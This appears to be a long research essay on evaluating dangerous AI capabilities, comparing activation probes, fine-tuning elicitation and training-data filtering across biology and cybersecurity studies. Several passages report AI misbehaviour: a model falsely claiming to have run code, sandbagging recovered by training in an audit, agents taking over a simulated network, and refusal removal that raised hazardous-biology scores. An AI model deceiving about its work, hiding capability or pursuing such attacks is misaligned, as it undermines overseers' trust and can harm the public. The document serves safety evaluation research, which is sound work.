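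The probes read the activations of four open models just before the models began to respond. Their predictions were correct on all three questions for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 test requests. Classifiers that used only the text were right for 83% to 86%, so the wording alone carried much of the information. The researchers also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording, such as one that mentions a report called "Current Stock" but already contains the number the user wants. On these, the probes' accuracy fell to between 58% and 62%, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers.

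The models were less accurate than the probes. When the researchers asked the models to classify the ordinary requests in words, the models got all three answers right 54% to 69% of the time. This comparison favours the probes because they were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the models were given four examples.

The study concerns what a request requires, not what the model can do. A probe could correctly detect that setting an alarm requires an action even if the model had no access to a clock. The manual model might represent that "open this lock" requires a physical action, although it has no arm. Choo and colleagues state that they didn't test whether models use this information to choose tools or can plan and carry out the task.

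*Agent Safety From Within* uses probes to judge from the complete record of an agent's run whether anything unsafe happened. Across six sets of runs, the basic probe had an average macro-F1 score of 80.7 out of 100, a measure that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe runs. A version that combined several layers scored 86.2, and the best existing safety classifier scored 62.3. When the researchers left each set out of training in turn, the combined version's average fell to 65.7, compared with 61.1 for the best existing classifier.

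The researchers give the record of a task to a second model and probe that model's activations, not those of the agent that carried out the task. Some of the records came from agents built on closed models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, whose activations the researchers never saw. The probe's score therefore depends on how well the second model represents what happened, and a model can do this without being able to carry out the task itself.

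The label also doesn't measure what an agent can do. A run counts as unsafe if any step was unsafe, whether or not the agent achieved anything. A clumsy attempt at a harmful task and an expert one would get the same label, and a harmless run by a very capable agent would count as safe. The method could still be useful for monitoring.

### Matching the evidence to the capability

How much a probe can show about a skill depends on how much of the task remains after the probe's reading. The table is ordered roughly from tasks that are complete at that point to tasks that have barely begun. Its last row covers using probes to rule out a capability.

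| Kind of capability | Internal evidence that could bear on it | What the evidence could support |
|---|---|---|
| Making one prediction from one input, such as ranking mutations | A probe's score on new examples, compared with the same kind of probe on an unrelated model | The model and probe together can do the task at that level |
| Answering a question after written reasoning | A probe that predicts success before the answer, compared with a classifier that sees only the question | Which questions the model is more likely to get wrong |
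| Planning in a visible and predictable setting, such as Sokoban | A readable plan, and a change in behaviour when researchers alter it | The model makes plans and uses them, but its success rate remains unknown |
| Choosing a suitable tool | A probe for what the request requires, and a change in the choice of tool when researchers alter that information | The model recognises the need and acts on it, but may still use the tool badly |
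| Recovering from mistakes | A probe for whether the model registers an error, and a change in its next action when researchers alter that signal | Whether the model fails to notice errors or notices them and fails to act |
| Completing a long task with tools | Probes for what the agent must keep track of, tested on repeated attempts at the same task | Where runs go wrong, but only complete runs can establish a success rate |
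| Any task that depends on a particular piece of information | Strong probes that fail to find it, and good reason to think that no other method or source would do | The model can't do the task under those conditions |

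## What fine-tuning shows that probes miss

A probe leaves a model's weights unchanged, so it can't show what the model would do after a little more training. Fine-tuning tests this directly, though it is slower and more expensive than probing. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and a developer can do the same before release to see what others might make it do.

### Two kinds of search

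Fitting a probe and fine-tuning a model are both searches for the best values of some numbers. Let θ be the model's weights, h(x) the activations it computes for a text x, and y the correct label. Fitting a probe means:

choose g from V to minimise the average of −log g(y | h(x)), with θ fixed

As before, V is the class of probes, and g(y | h(x)) is the probability that a probe gives the correct label.

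In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) write out the corresponding goals for fine-tuning. In their version, x is a task, y is a whole response, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that response.

- Supervised fine-tuning: choose new weights to maximise the total of log π(y | x) over a set of example responses.
- Reinforcement learning: choose new weights to maximise the average of R(x, y) over the model's own responses.

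R is 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, so its average is the model's success rate. Reinforcement learning therefore directly increases this rate, which defines an executable capability. Supervised fine-tuning increases it only indirectly, by making the model's responses more like successful ones.

Both searches start from the existing weights and usually stay close to them. Developers limit the number of training steps, and in reinforcement learning they often penalize large shifts from the original model's output probabilities.

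When a task consists of one prediction, a probe can find nearly as much as fine-tuning does, as Wei and colleagues' probe did with the genome model Evo 2. The two tests differ more on long tasks, because the model passes through many internal states and a change to its weights can affect all of them. For example, a probe might detect from the internal states of a robot arm's model that a pin has slipped, while reinforcement learning could find weights that make the arm go back and set the pin again.

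### What training can change

Fine-tuning can raise a model's success rate by changing any of the following:

- *Willingness*: the manual model knows how to open the lock but refuses to explain, and training makes it answer.
- *Answer format*: the model gives the right number of pins in a sentence, while the grading program accepts only a digit.
- *Tool use*: the model learns to look through the camera before it moves the arm, or to search the internet for a manual it never memorised.
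- *Persistence*: the model stops giving up after one failed attempt, or stops repeating an approach that isn't working.
- *Combining skills*: the model can hold the lock steady and can lift a pin, and it learns to do both together.

None of these changes requires the model to learn a new fact about locks. A probe for locksmithing concepts could give the same reading before and after training, even if the model's success rate rose from zero to 90%.

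Evaluators can't tell from a higher score which of these changed. They can find out by training the model in stages, for instance by removing refusals first and then adding a tool, and measuring it after each stage.

### Elicitation and teaching

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability the model already has, which is elicitation, or give it one it lacked, which is teaching. Two models might both score zero on a dangerous task, but one might succeed after fine-tuning on a single example, while the other might need thousands. The first model is a much more urgent problem because people with few resources could bring out its ability.

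Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the difference. They train a model on labelled examples in sequence. Before the model learns from each example, they record how many bits it would take to encode the correct label using the model's predictions. This cost is −log₂ of the probability the model gave that label, the same penalty that measured usable information for probes. They add up these costs and subtract what the same number of new labels would cost under the final model:

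EDL = (cost of label 1 + … + cost of label n) − n × (final model's average cost per new label)

Excess description length (EDL) measures information. To see why, imagine two people with identical copies of a model, only one of whom has the labels. She sends the labels one at a time, and after each one both people update their copies in the same way. EDL is the length of the part of her message that the model has retained as information useful for predicting new examples.

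Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 yes-or-no labels. It starts by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and ends with an average loss of 0.1 bits on new examples. If the loss drops to 0.1 after the first 10 labels, the total is 10 × 1 + 990 × 0.1 = 109 bits. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 leaves an EDL of 9 bits. If the loss instead falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 over the whole training run, it averages 0.55, so the total is 550 bits and the EDL is 450. Both models end up equally good, but the second took in 50 times as much information during training.

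The trend is also informative. The table shows the same two models if training had stopped after 100 labels.

| | EDL after 100 labels | Per label | EDL after 1,000 labels | Per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost drops after 10 labels | 9 bits | 0.09 | 9 bits | 0.009 |
| Cost falls steadily | 4.5 bits | 0.045 | 450 bits | 0.45 |

According to Donoway and colleagues, EDL per example keeps falling in elicitation as the training set grows, because the extra examples add little. In teaching it can rise, because the model needs many examples before it can predict new ones well. A low EDL can mislead evaluators who have little data. In the table, the model that learns slowly has the lower EDL after 100 labels because it has hardly learned anything yet. A low EDL suggests elicitation only if the model's performance has also improved a lot.

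A model can memorise random labels, but this doesn't improve its predictions on new examples, so the EDL is about zero. Random labels are therefore a useful check, much as they were for Hewitt and Liang's probes.

*Bits That Count*, which tests the measure on real models, reports that a few bits from a single example can sometimes unlock a large share of a model's best performance. Teaching a model to reach a similar level took orders of magnitude more information. Donoway and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers first taught a model multiplication in one notation and then trained it on a related task. The earlier training cut the information needed roughly 10- to 100-fold and changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers controlled whether the model had the skill.

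### How little training can be enough

Another way to measure elicitation is to restrict how many of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) training may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Training between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands recovered 95% of the improvement. These are tiny fractions of the billions of parameters in a modern language model, and it's hard to see how 100 numbers could hold a complex new skill.

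Part of such a gain may come from format. A model can quickly learn to write "The answer is 5" instead of "5", which sharply improves its predictions without making it better at the task. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer when calculating EDL.

A model can also get better at predicting text without getting much better at solving problems. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on as few as 29 examples of reasoning written by DeepSeek R1. The 32-billion-parameter model became much better at reasoning tasks. The models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters became better at predicting reasoning text they hadn't seen, but they improved only slightly or got worse at the tasks. An evaluator who calculated EDL from that text could find that the small models had absorbed useful information,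 even though they had gained little or no ability to solve the problems.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses restricted training to look for behaviours that ordinary tests miss. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but it showed no sign of this on the researchers' test prompts. The researchers trained it on examples of three behaviours: making such claims, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs. A large earlier search had found prompts that triggered the false claims, but none that triggered the other two behaviours.

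Kane and colleagues fine-tuned a model using an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to it. When they trained only 5% of the adapter, the model's score for false claims reached 64% of its score with the whole adapter trained, while its scores for the other two behaviours reached 0%. Training the whole adapter taught the model all three behaviours, which hid this difference. This suggests that evaluators should train a model less to find out what it already does and more to find out what it could learn. However, the researchers studied how readily models do things they can already do, so their method isn't yet a test for skills. They also haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

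EDL depends on the training method, so comparisons make sense only if the method stays the same. Donoway and colleagues developed it for supervised fine-tuning and write that extending it to reinforcement learning needs more work. Research on whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills has instead relied on artificial tasks, in which researchers control exactly what the model knows beforehand.

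### Learning to combine known skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that change a string of text and gave them meaningless names, such as func_16. If one function removed vowels and another reversed the string, applying them in that order to "lock" would give "lck" and then "kcl". The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B every function separately, then hid the definitions and trained it further in one of several ways. They tested it on combinations of functions that had not appeared together in that later training.

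| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitating correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

More training on individual functions did little to help the model combine them. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions helped a great deal, and the improvement carried over to longer chains, with the success rate on four-function problems rising from 1% to about 15%. Most of the remaining failures came from applying a single function wrongly, not from misunderstanding how the functions fitted together, so the model had learned to combine them.

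The skill even carried over to Countdown, a number puzzle. A model that had learned Countdown's basic operations but had practised combining only string functions solved 35% of the harder puzzles.

Other experiments also found that practising skills separately isn't enough. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models that had mastered two mathematical skills through reinforcement learning usually failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same pattern in three model families. Training on combined problems can also help with ordinary mathematics. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on problems made by joining two questions did better on problems made by joining three. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, went from 40% to 69%, and the largest, with 30 billion, from 58% to 78%.

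Some combinations are harder to learn than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) also used Countdown and found that models first mastered solutions that divide the work evenly between short subtasks. They learned long, lopsided chains later, and some kinds stayed unreliable.

### When there is no success to reward

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows that a model can have every part of a skill and still fail to learn the whole skill through reinforcement learning. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applying them in turn to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. The models did each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that mixed the two, even with 64 attempts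 at each. Qu then gave each model the same reinforcement learning, either straight away or after it had seen 100 worked examples of mixed problems.

| Model | No mixed examples: before → after | 100 mixed examples: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% |

Without mixed examples, two of the models learned nothing because none of their attempts succeeded, which left nothing to reward. Gemma improved because it occasionally succeeded. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. A model with that success rate would score zero on the test's 9,600 attempts about 64% of the time. An evaluator who concluded from Gemma's zero that it couldn't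 solve the problems would have been badly wrong.

Testing the parts of a task separately can also make a model seem to lack a skill that it can use within a longer solution. Qu trained other versions of the models on the first operation alone and then on 300 mixed examples. When asked to perform only the second operation, the Qwen2.5 version succeeded 1% of the time. Yet it solved 0.5% of the mixed problems, all of which required that operation, and reinforcement learning raised this to 39.9%.

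*Safety Cases* advises trusting supervised fine-tuning more than a failed attempt at reinforcement learning. Qu's experiment supports that advice, but Yuan and colleagues' experiment complicates it, because supervised fine-tuning alone missed most of what reinforcement learning could achieve. The most thorough check would train the model on examples first, then use reinforcement learning to find out how capable it can become.

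### New skills or better use of old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. As Qu explains, the main evidence for the second view is that an untrained model often catches up with a trained one when both get enough attempts at a problem. Yuan and colleagues reply that these comparisons mostly used problems the untrained model could already solve, so there was little pressure to learn anything new.

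Krishnamurthy and colleagues' own experiment supports the second view. They taught versions of a small model to solve disguised arithmetic problems by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or either way. All three versions scored about 80%. They then trained each version on longer problems with reinforcement learning. The version that knew both methods learned which suited each problem and reached at least 95%, while the forward version levelled off at about 60% and the backward version at about 50%. None of the versions developed a new method. The initial scores therefore did not show how much each version could improve with further training.

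Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) take an intermediate position in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*. In their artificial task, reinforcement learning merged basic steps into reliable strategies that the model reused, but only if the original training had organised those steps into procedures rather than just included them. If a skill is missing, reinforcement learning may not supply it. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) left a third of the basic skills out of a model's reinforcement learning and found that the model did not recover them by itself.

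Whether reinforcement learning gave Gemma a new skill or amplified an existing one matters less for judging danger than it seems. Gemma could already mix operations before training, but it succeeded perhaps once in 21,000 attempts, which was of little use to someone who needed a correct answer. After training, it succeeded almost half the time, often enough to be useful for the task.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

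Before OpenAI released the downloadable weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, and could train an existing model further but not build one like it. They then used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

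In biology, scores rose substantially. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After training, it scored above the experts' level of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to two changes: the model stopped refusing, and it used a web browser. The browser gave the model access to facts that its weights didn't need to contain, and probing the model's activations beforehand could not have found facts that were only on the internet.

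The trained model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created training data specifically for that task. It also did worse on most of OpenAI's biology tests than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold.

Training helped much less in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles and tested it on harder ones intended for professionals. Its score rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. They also tested it on five simulated networks, four of them easy. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of these without hints, and training made no difference.

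The two changes that had helped in biology helped little in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model did not try to use its browser 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Other methods, including imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, added at most four percentage points.

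Most of the failures the researchers observed were not specific to cybersecurity. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, overlooked hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. A probe for cybersecurity concepts would not have detected these problems. It might have found plenty of relevant knowledge in a model that couldn't finish one easy network, and it would have missed the added risk from a later model that had the same knowledge but managed its time better.

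However, the zero on the simulated networks is weak evidence about what fine-tuning could achieve, because the model trained on short puzzles and was never rewarded for completing a long operation. Practising separate skills may not teach a model to combine them, as Yuan and colleagues found with string functions. The researchers also estimated, by extrapolating from the model's results, that it would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

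The results are also weak evidence about current models. gpt-oss is more than a year old, and the Zero Energy results show that models have since become much better at the general agent skills it lacked.

### When training fails to find an ability

Fine-tuning often gives a more informative result than prompting. Prompting a model that doesn't refuse is more convenient, according to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, because developers can use the same model to test many abilities. Fine-tuning takes a separate effort for each dangerous task. It can also counter deliberate underperformance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report an audit by AISI and its partners in which training recovered performance that one team had hidden in test models, while probes were less reliable. But a model may still fail after fine-tuning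 only because it had the wrong training.

Good training data are scarce for dangerous tasks. Wallace and colleagues had many cryptography puzzles but no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software. Experts have to write or check much of the data, and for some tasks there is no successful example for a model to imitate.

Reinforcement learning needs fewer examples, but on long tasks the rewards may be too rare. Suppose a task has 100 steps, one mistake ruins it, and the model gets each step right 90% of the time. It would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts, and 10,000 attempts would have a 23% chance of producing at least one success. AISI estimates that a long attempt at a simulated network with Claude Opus 4.6 costs $85. At that price, 10,000 attempts would cost $850,000.

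Evaluators can reduce this problem by rewarding partial progress or by starting the model partway through the task. Qu suggests giving a model different numbers of opening steps from a correct solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. If the model never succeeds from the beginning but usually does when given the first 20 steps, the evaluator knows where to concentrate the training. The result also matters for misuse, because a skilled person could do those 20 steps and leave the rest to the model.

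If the scaffold is weak, an ability can go undetected no matter how much the model is trained. In the gpt-oss study, the agents had a browser or a command line and little else. Wallace and colleagues note that more elaborate scaffolds, which help an agent keep track of its progress and pass subtasks to other agents, had improved results in earlier research. Such scaffolds might have helped with the problems that stopped gpt-oss.

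When fine-tuning does succeed, it may have taught the model the ability instead of revealing it, in which case the result overstates what the original model could do. For a model with public weights, this hardly matters if an attacker could do the same training and get the same ability. It matters more for a model that people can use only through a company's website. If users can't train the model, they can't get an ability that took thousands of expert examples to teach, but a good prompt may be enough to bring out one that took a single example.

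## Missing knowledge and missing capability

Training a model on a dangerous task is slow, and good data for it are scarce. A developer might therefore hope to show that a model can't do the task with a shorter argument:

1. The task requires a certain fact.
2. The model lacks that fact.
3. So the model cannot do the task.

The words "requires" and "lacks" refer to different things here. A task requires a fact to be available when the model acts on it. When developers say that a model lacks a fact, they usually mean that its weights don't store it. The robot arm may need the fact that a lock has five pins, but that fact could come from outside its memory.

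### Four ways around a missing fact

- *Looking it up*: the arm's scaffold includes the manual or an internet search.
- *Working it out*: the arm counts the pins by touching each one.
- *Getting it from someone else*: the lock's owner or another AI agent supplies the number.
- *Doing without it*: the arm takes the door off its hinges.

The most familiar problem is that a model can look up knowledge it lacks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that online search limits what developers can guarantee by controlling a model's training. Models can also learn by experimenting, which is how those that took over AISI's Zero Energy network worked out much of what they needed. They can get outside help too, such as the hints that Wallace and colleagues gave models on simulated networks. And if a network has several weaknesses, an attacker doesn't need to know about any particular one.

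A rough formula shows how much these routes matter. Let K be the chance that the model either gets the fact or manages without it. It fails only if every route fails:

K = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − l)(1 − w)(1 − s)(1 − b)

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of recalling a fact (m), a 50% chance of looking it up (l), a 20% chance of working it out (w), a 30% chance of getting it from someone (s), and a 10% chance of bypassing the need for it (b). Then K, the chance that at least one of these routes works, is about 97%. If a developer removes the fact from the weights, m falls to zero, but K falls only to about 75%. These figures are invented and treat the routes as independent, which real ones often aren't. An unpublished fact is hard to look up, and few people can supply it.

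The claim that the model lacks the fact can also be wrong, either because probes missed it or because the training data contained it unnoticed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that early language models sometimes had knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data, such as basic French. Unwanted text often appears inside otherwise harmless documents, so a developer who removes only whole documents must either leave some of it in or discard a lot of good material.

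### When a missing fact does stop a model

The argument works when all five chances are close to zero. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, for example, a model without the dictionary could not have remembered, looked up or deduced its random numbers.

The time available also matters. Suppose the robot arm faces a padlock with a four-digit code that only the owner knows, and each guess takes five seconds. In ten minutes it can try 120 of the 10,000 codes, which gives it a 1.2% chance of opening the padlock. In 14 hours it can try them all, so not having the code only delays it.

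It is hard to be sure that a model can't supply a particular fact. OpenAI and the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote multiple-choice questions whose answers might require contacting a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. Wallace and colleagues report that gpt-oss still did well on them. For another test, OpenAI asked scientists to write down laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that weren't available online. Asking scientists is a better way to find unpublished knowledge than guessing what a model hasn't read.

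### Filtering out dual-use biology

The best experiment on missing knowledge is in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). It tested whether a model trained without text on dual-use biology, meaning biology with both beneficial and harmful uses, would still lack that knowledge after someone tried to teach it.

The researchers first filtered the training data, using a program that flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. The stronger version of the filter removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, the weaker version passed flagged documents to a small language model and kept those the model classified as harmless. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on all the data.

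"Deep Ignorance" measured biological knowledge with the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP, but had to revise it first, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, when chance is 25%. One revised version kept only the 868 questions that three other models couldn't answer from the options alone. Another scored each possible answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare them. On that second version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance, and the filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

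Next, the researchers simulated an attack by training the filtered models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out. The models' scores on hazardous biology stayed low, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores.

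This resistance is small in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and running it for longer would cost little more. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to get than computing time, since making the WMDP questions and training texts cost over $200,000.

The open-book test gave a very different result. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. One extra safeguard, which scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text, stopped them from using the abstract. However, no defence worked when the attacker both supplied the text and trained the model further.

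A model can lack knowledge, fail to learn it despite a fairly serious attempt to teach it, and still answer correctly when given the right page. A low closed-book score therefore doesn't show that a model is unable to answer. The result is much weaker evidence about dangerous tasks. The questions were trivial with the abstract, so the test mostly measured reading comprehension, and finishing a project takes far more than picking the right option after reading a paragraph.

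The models were also small. They had no training in following instructions, used no tools and carried out no multi-step tasks. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original WMDP questions. A larger model might reconstruct more of the missing biology from neighbouring subjects, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

Multiple-choice scores can also overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false biology, expecting this to make them harder to teach, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. False documents can't have taught them the right answers, so the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

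The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to obey from almost anywhere. Filtering still requires someone to find the relevant documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that confines unwanted knowledge to chosen parts of a model, so that developers can delete those parts later. This method can work even when developers have identified only half of the harmful examples, in which case filtering fails.

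### Halving the biology data

When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues checked the effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that scored similarly on general tests but was trained without that cut in biology data. They trained both models to stop refusing and then tested them on biology.

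The biology scores of gpt-oss were in line with its general ability. They should have been lower if the cut had worked.

This is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the material on a subject is very different from removing it. If a fact appears in ten documents and a developer discards each with a probability of one half, the chance that all ten disappear is 1 in 1,024. Allen-Zhu and Li's small models learned to answer questions about people from five differently worded biographies of each person, so the surviving copies of a well-documented fact may be enough for a model to learn it. Facts that appear only once or twice are the most likely to be lost, and their loss may hardly change the score on a broad biology test.

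The two models compared may also differ in other ways, so a small effect could have gone undetected. Wallace and colleagues find the result somewhat reassuring, because if gpt-oss was not visibly worse for having less biology text, an attacker may not gain much by adding more. But they acknowledge that restoring the filtered documents might make the model more capable, since many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge of the world than on reasoning.

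### Removing cyberattack material from Kimi

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which builds on its earlier model Kimi K3. Moonshot had noticed that its models got steadily better at exploiting software flaws with more training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security-related text in the general data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both before the release and kept the general coding tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing the weights of a model more capable of cyberattacks than any existing one.

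To measure the effect of the cuts, Moonshot also trained a version without them. In its in-house test, an agent receives a program's source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to exploit it. Constantin (2026) reports the scores of all three models in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
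| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

Cutting the material doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3.

K3.1 Pro kept most of the skill partly because it has the same base as K3, and the cuts couldn't remove what that base had already learned. The test's source code and hint also supplied some of the necessary information. General coding practice involves much of the same work as exploiting a flaw, such as reading unfamiliar code, running it and finding out why it failed. We therefore can't infer from Moonshot's results how a model with no knowledge of security would do, but they do show that taking domain material out of the later stages of training can leave most of a skill in place.

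### Knowledge and execution skill

Domain knowledge can vary separately from general execution skill, which here covers planning, execution and repair in any subject.

| | Weaker execution skill | Stronger execution skill |
|---|---|---|
| More domain knowledge | Kimi K3 in cybersecurity: understood the basics but struggled to sustain a long attack | GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity: took over Zero Energy in every run it finished |
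| Less domain knowledge | The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* in biology: at chance on one test, and never trained to act as agents | GPT-5 adding up numbers: had stored none of them but handled more than 2,000 once it had the dictionary |

Two assessments place Kimi K3 in the top left. NIST reports that it reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes its gap with the leading models less to a lack of basic security knowledge than to lower reliability over long operations and less ability to adapt after setbacks. Kimi K3 is weaker relative to the current leading models, but at the end of 2025 no publicly evaluated model had solved anything on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, and Kimi K3 has since solved some.

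A model that can carry out multi-step tasks but lacks hazardous knowledge may need only one document to have both, so filtering its training data gives little protection on its own when the missing facts are easy to find. If a model has the knowledge but can't carry out the tasks, its developer may soon add that ability for unrelated reasons.

### Danger without new domain data

A model may know enough to carry out a dangerous task but keep failing because it loses track of its progress or gives up too soon. Its developer might then train it to run spreadsheets, repair software and plan deliveries, or someone else might build it a better scaffold. Neither change adds knowledge of the dangerous subject, but the model may now be able to finish the task because the abilities it lacked were general.

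Multiplying K by the earlier formula for step accuracy p over H steps shows how large the effect could be:

chance of success = K × p^H

On a task of 100 steps, a model that always has the facts it needs (K = 1) and gets 99% of steps right will succeed 37% of the time. If filtering reduces K to 0.8 while general training raises step accuracy to 99.9%, the chance of success nearly doubles to 72% despite the filtering.

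Moonshot's results suggest that general training can improve a model's ability to exploit security flaws. Between Kimi K3 and the released K3.1 Pro, the company removed security material from the later training and added a great deal of reinforcement learning in hundreds of other areas, and the score on the exploitation test more than doubled. The failures of gpt-oss on simulated networks also suggest this, since the model wasted time and misused tools, and general training could fix both problems.

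This argument has limits. Moonshot's filter may have missed some security material, and the model may have learned about software flaws incidentally from the coding tasks that were kept, so "no new domain data" is an idealisation. Coding and hacking are also unusually closely related. General training seems less likely to help as much with growing cells, where part of the difficulty is physical and much of the useful practice happens at a bench. I expect the argument to hold well for cybersecurity and for biological design on a computer, but less well for laboratory work.

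O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model with a search tool may offer limited help, because a person could use the same tool without the model. This is reasonable if the model only finds and repeats information, but less reassuring if it can also act on what it finds, because a person who can run the same search may still be unable to carry out the task.

### Would knowledge tests raise alarms about every capable model?

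If we treat knowledge as a warning sign even in models that are poor at multi-step tasks, we will flag nearly every capable model. A model has to know biology to be useful to biologists, and a model that programs well will know a lot about how programs fail. A warning that applies to nearly every capable model doesn't help people decide which ones to release.

I think this objection is mostly right about high scores. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and a knowledge test flags 99% of the dangerous ones and 95% of the rest. A flagged model then has a 10.4% chance of being dangerous, barely above the original 10%. An unflagged model has about a 2% chance, so a low score is informative with these invented figures. It is less informative if the model took the test closed-book and users will have a search engine.

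A high knowledge score is not in itself cause for alarm, but it means that missing facts are unlikely to be what stops the model. Any reassurance then has to rest on the model's failures at carrying out the task, which can disappear with the next scaffold. Evaluators should therefore repeat the agent tests after each major change to the model or its tools, including changes unrelated to biology or security, and should not treat the knowledge score as conclusive.

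### Which inability claims would hold up?

A developer who has only a low closed-book score can claim that the model is unlikely to answer such questions from memory when they are asked in the test's format. Records showing that the relevant text was kept out of the training data strengthen this claim if the filter was thorough, but removing only half of that text would not be enough. Neither the score nor the records show what the model can do when given a relevant document.

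If a model resists further training, its developer can state how much training it withstood, for example that an attacker with 300 million tokens of relevant text could not restore the missing knowledge in 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues regard their own attacks as only a lower limit on what a better attacker might achieve, so the developer should state which methods it tried as well as the amount of training.

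To claim that the model can't do a whole task, the developer needs to test it on that task or a close substitute, and should first give it the facts by supplying documents, allowing searches and offering the hints a knowledgeable accomplice could provide. If the model still fails, missing knowledge probably isn't the reason, and the claim will still hold when somebody finds the right web page. The claim will apply only to the scaffold and budget used in the test, and the developer will have to test again when general training improves the model's execution.

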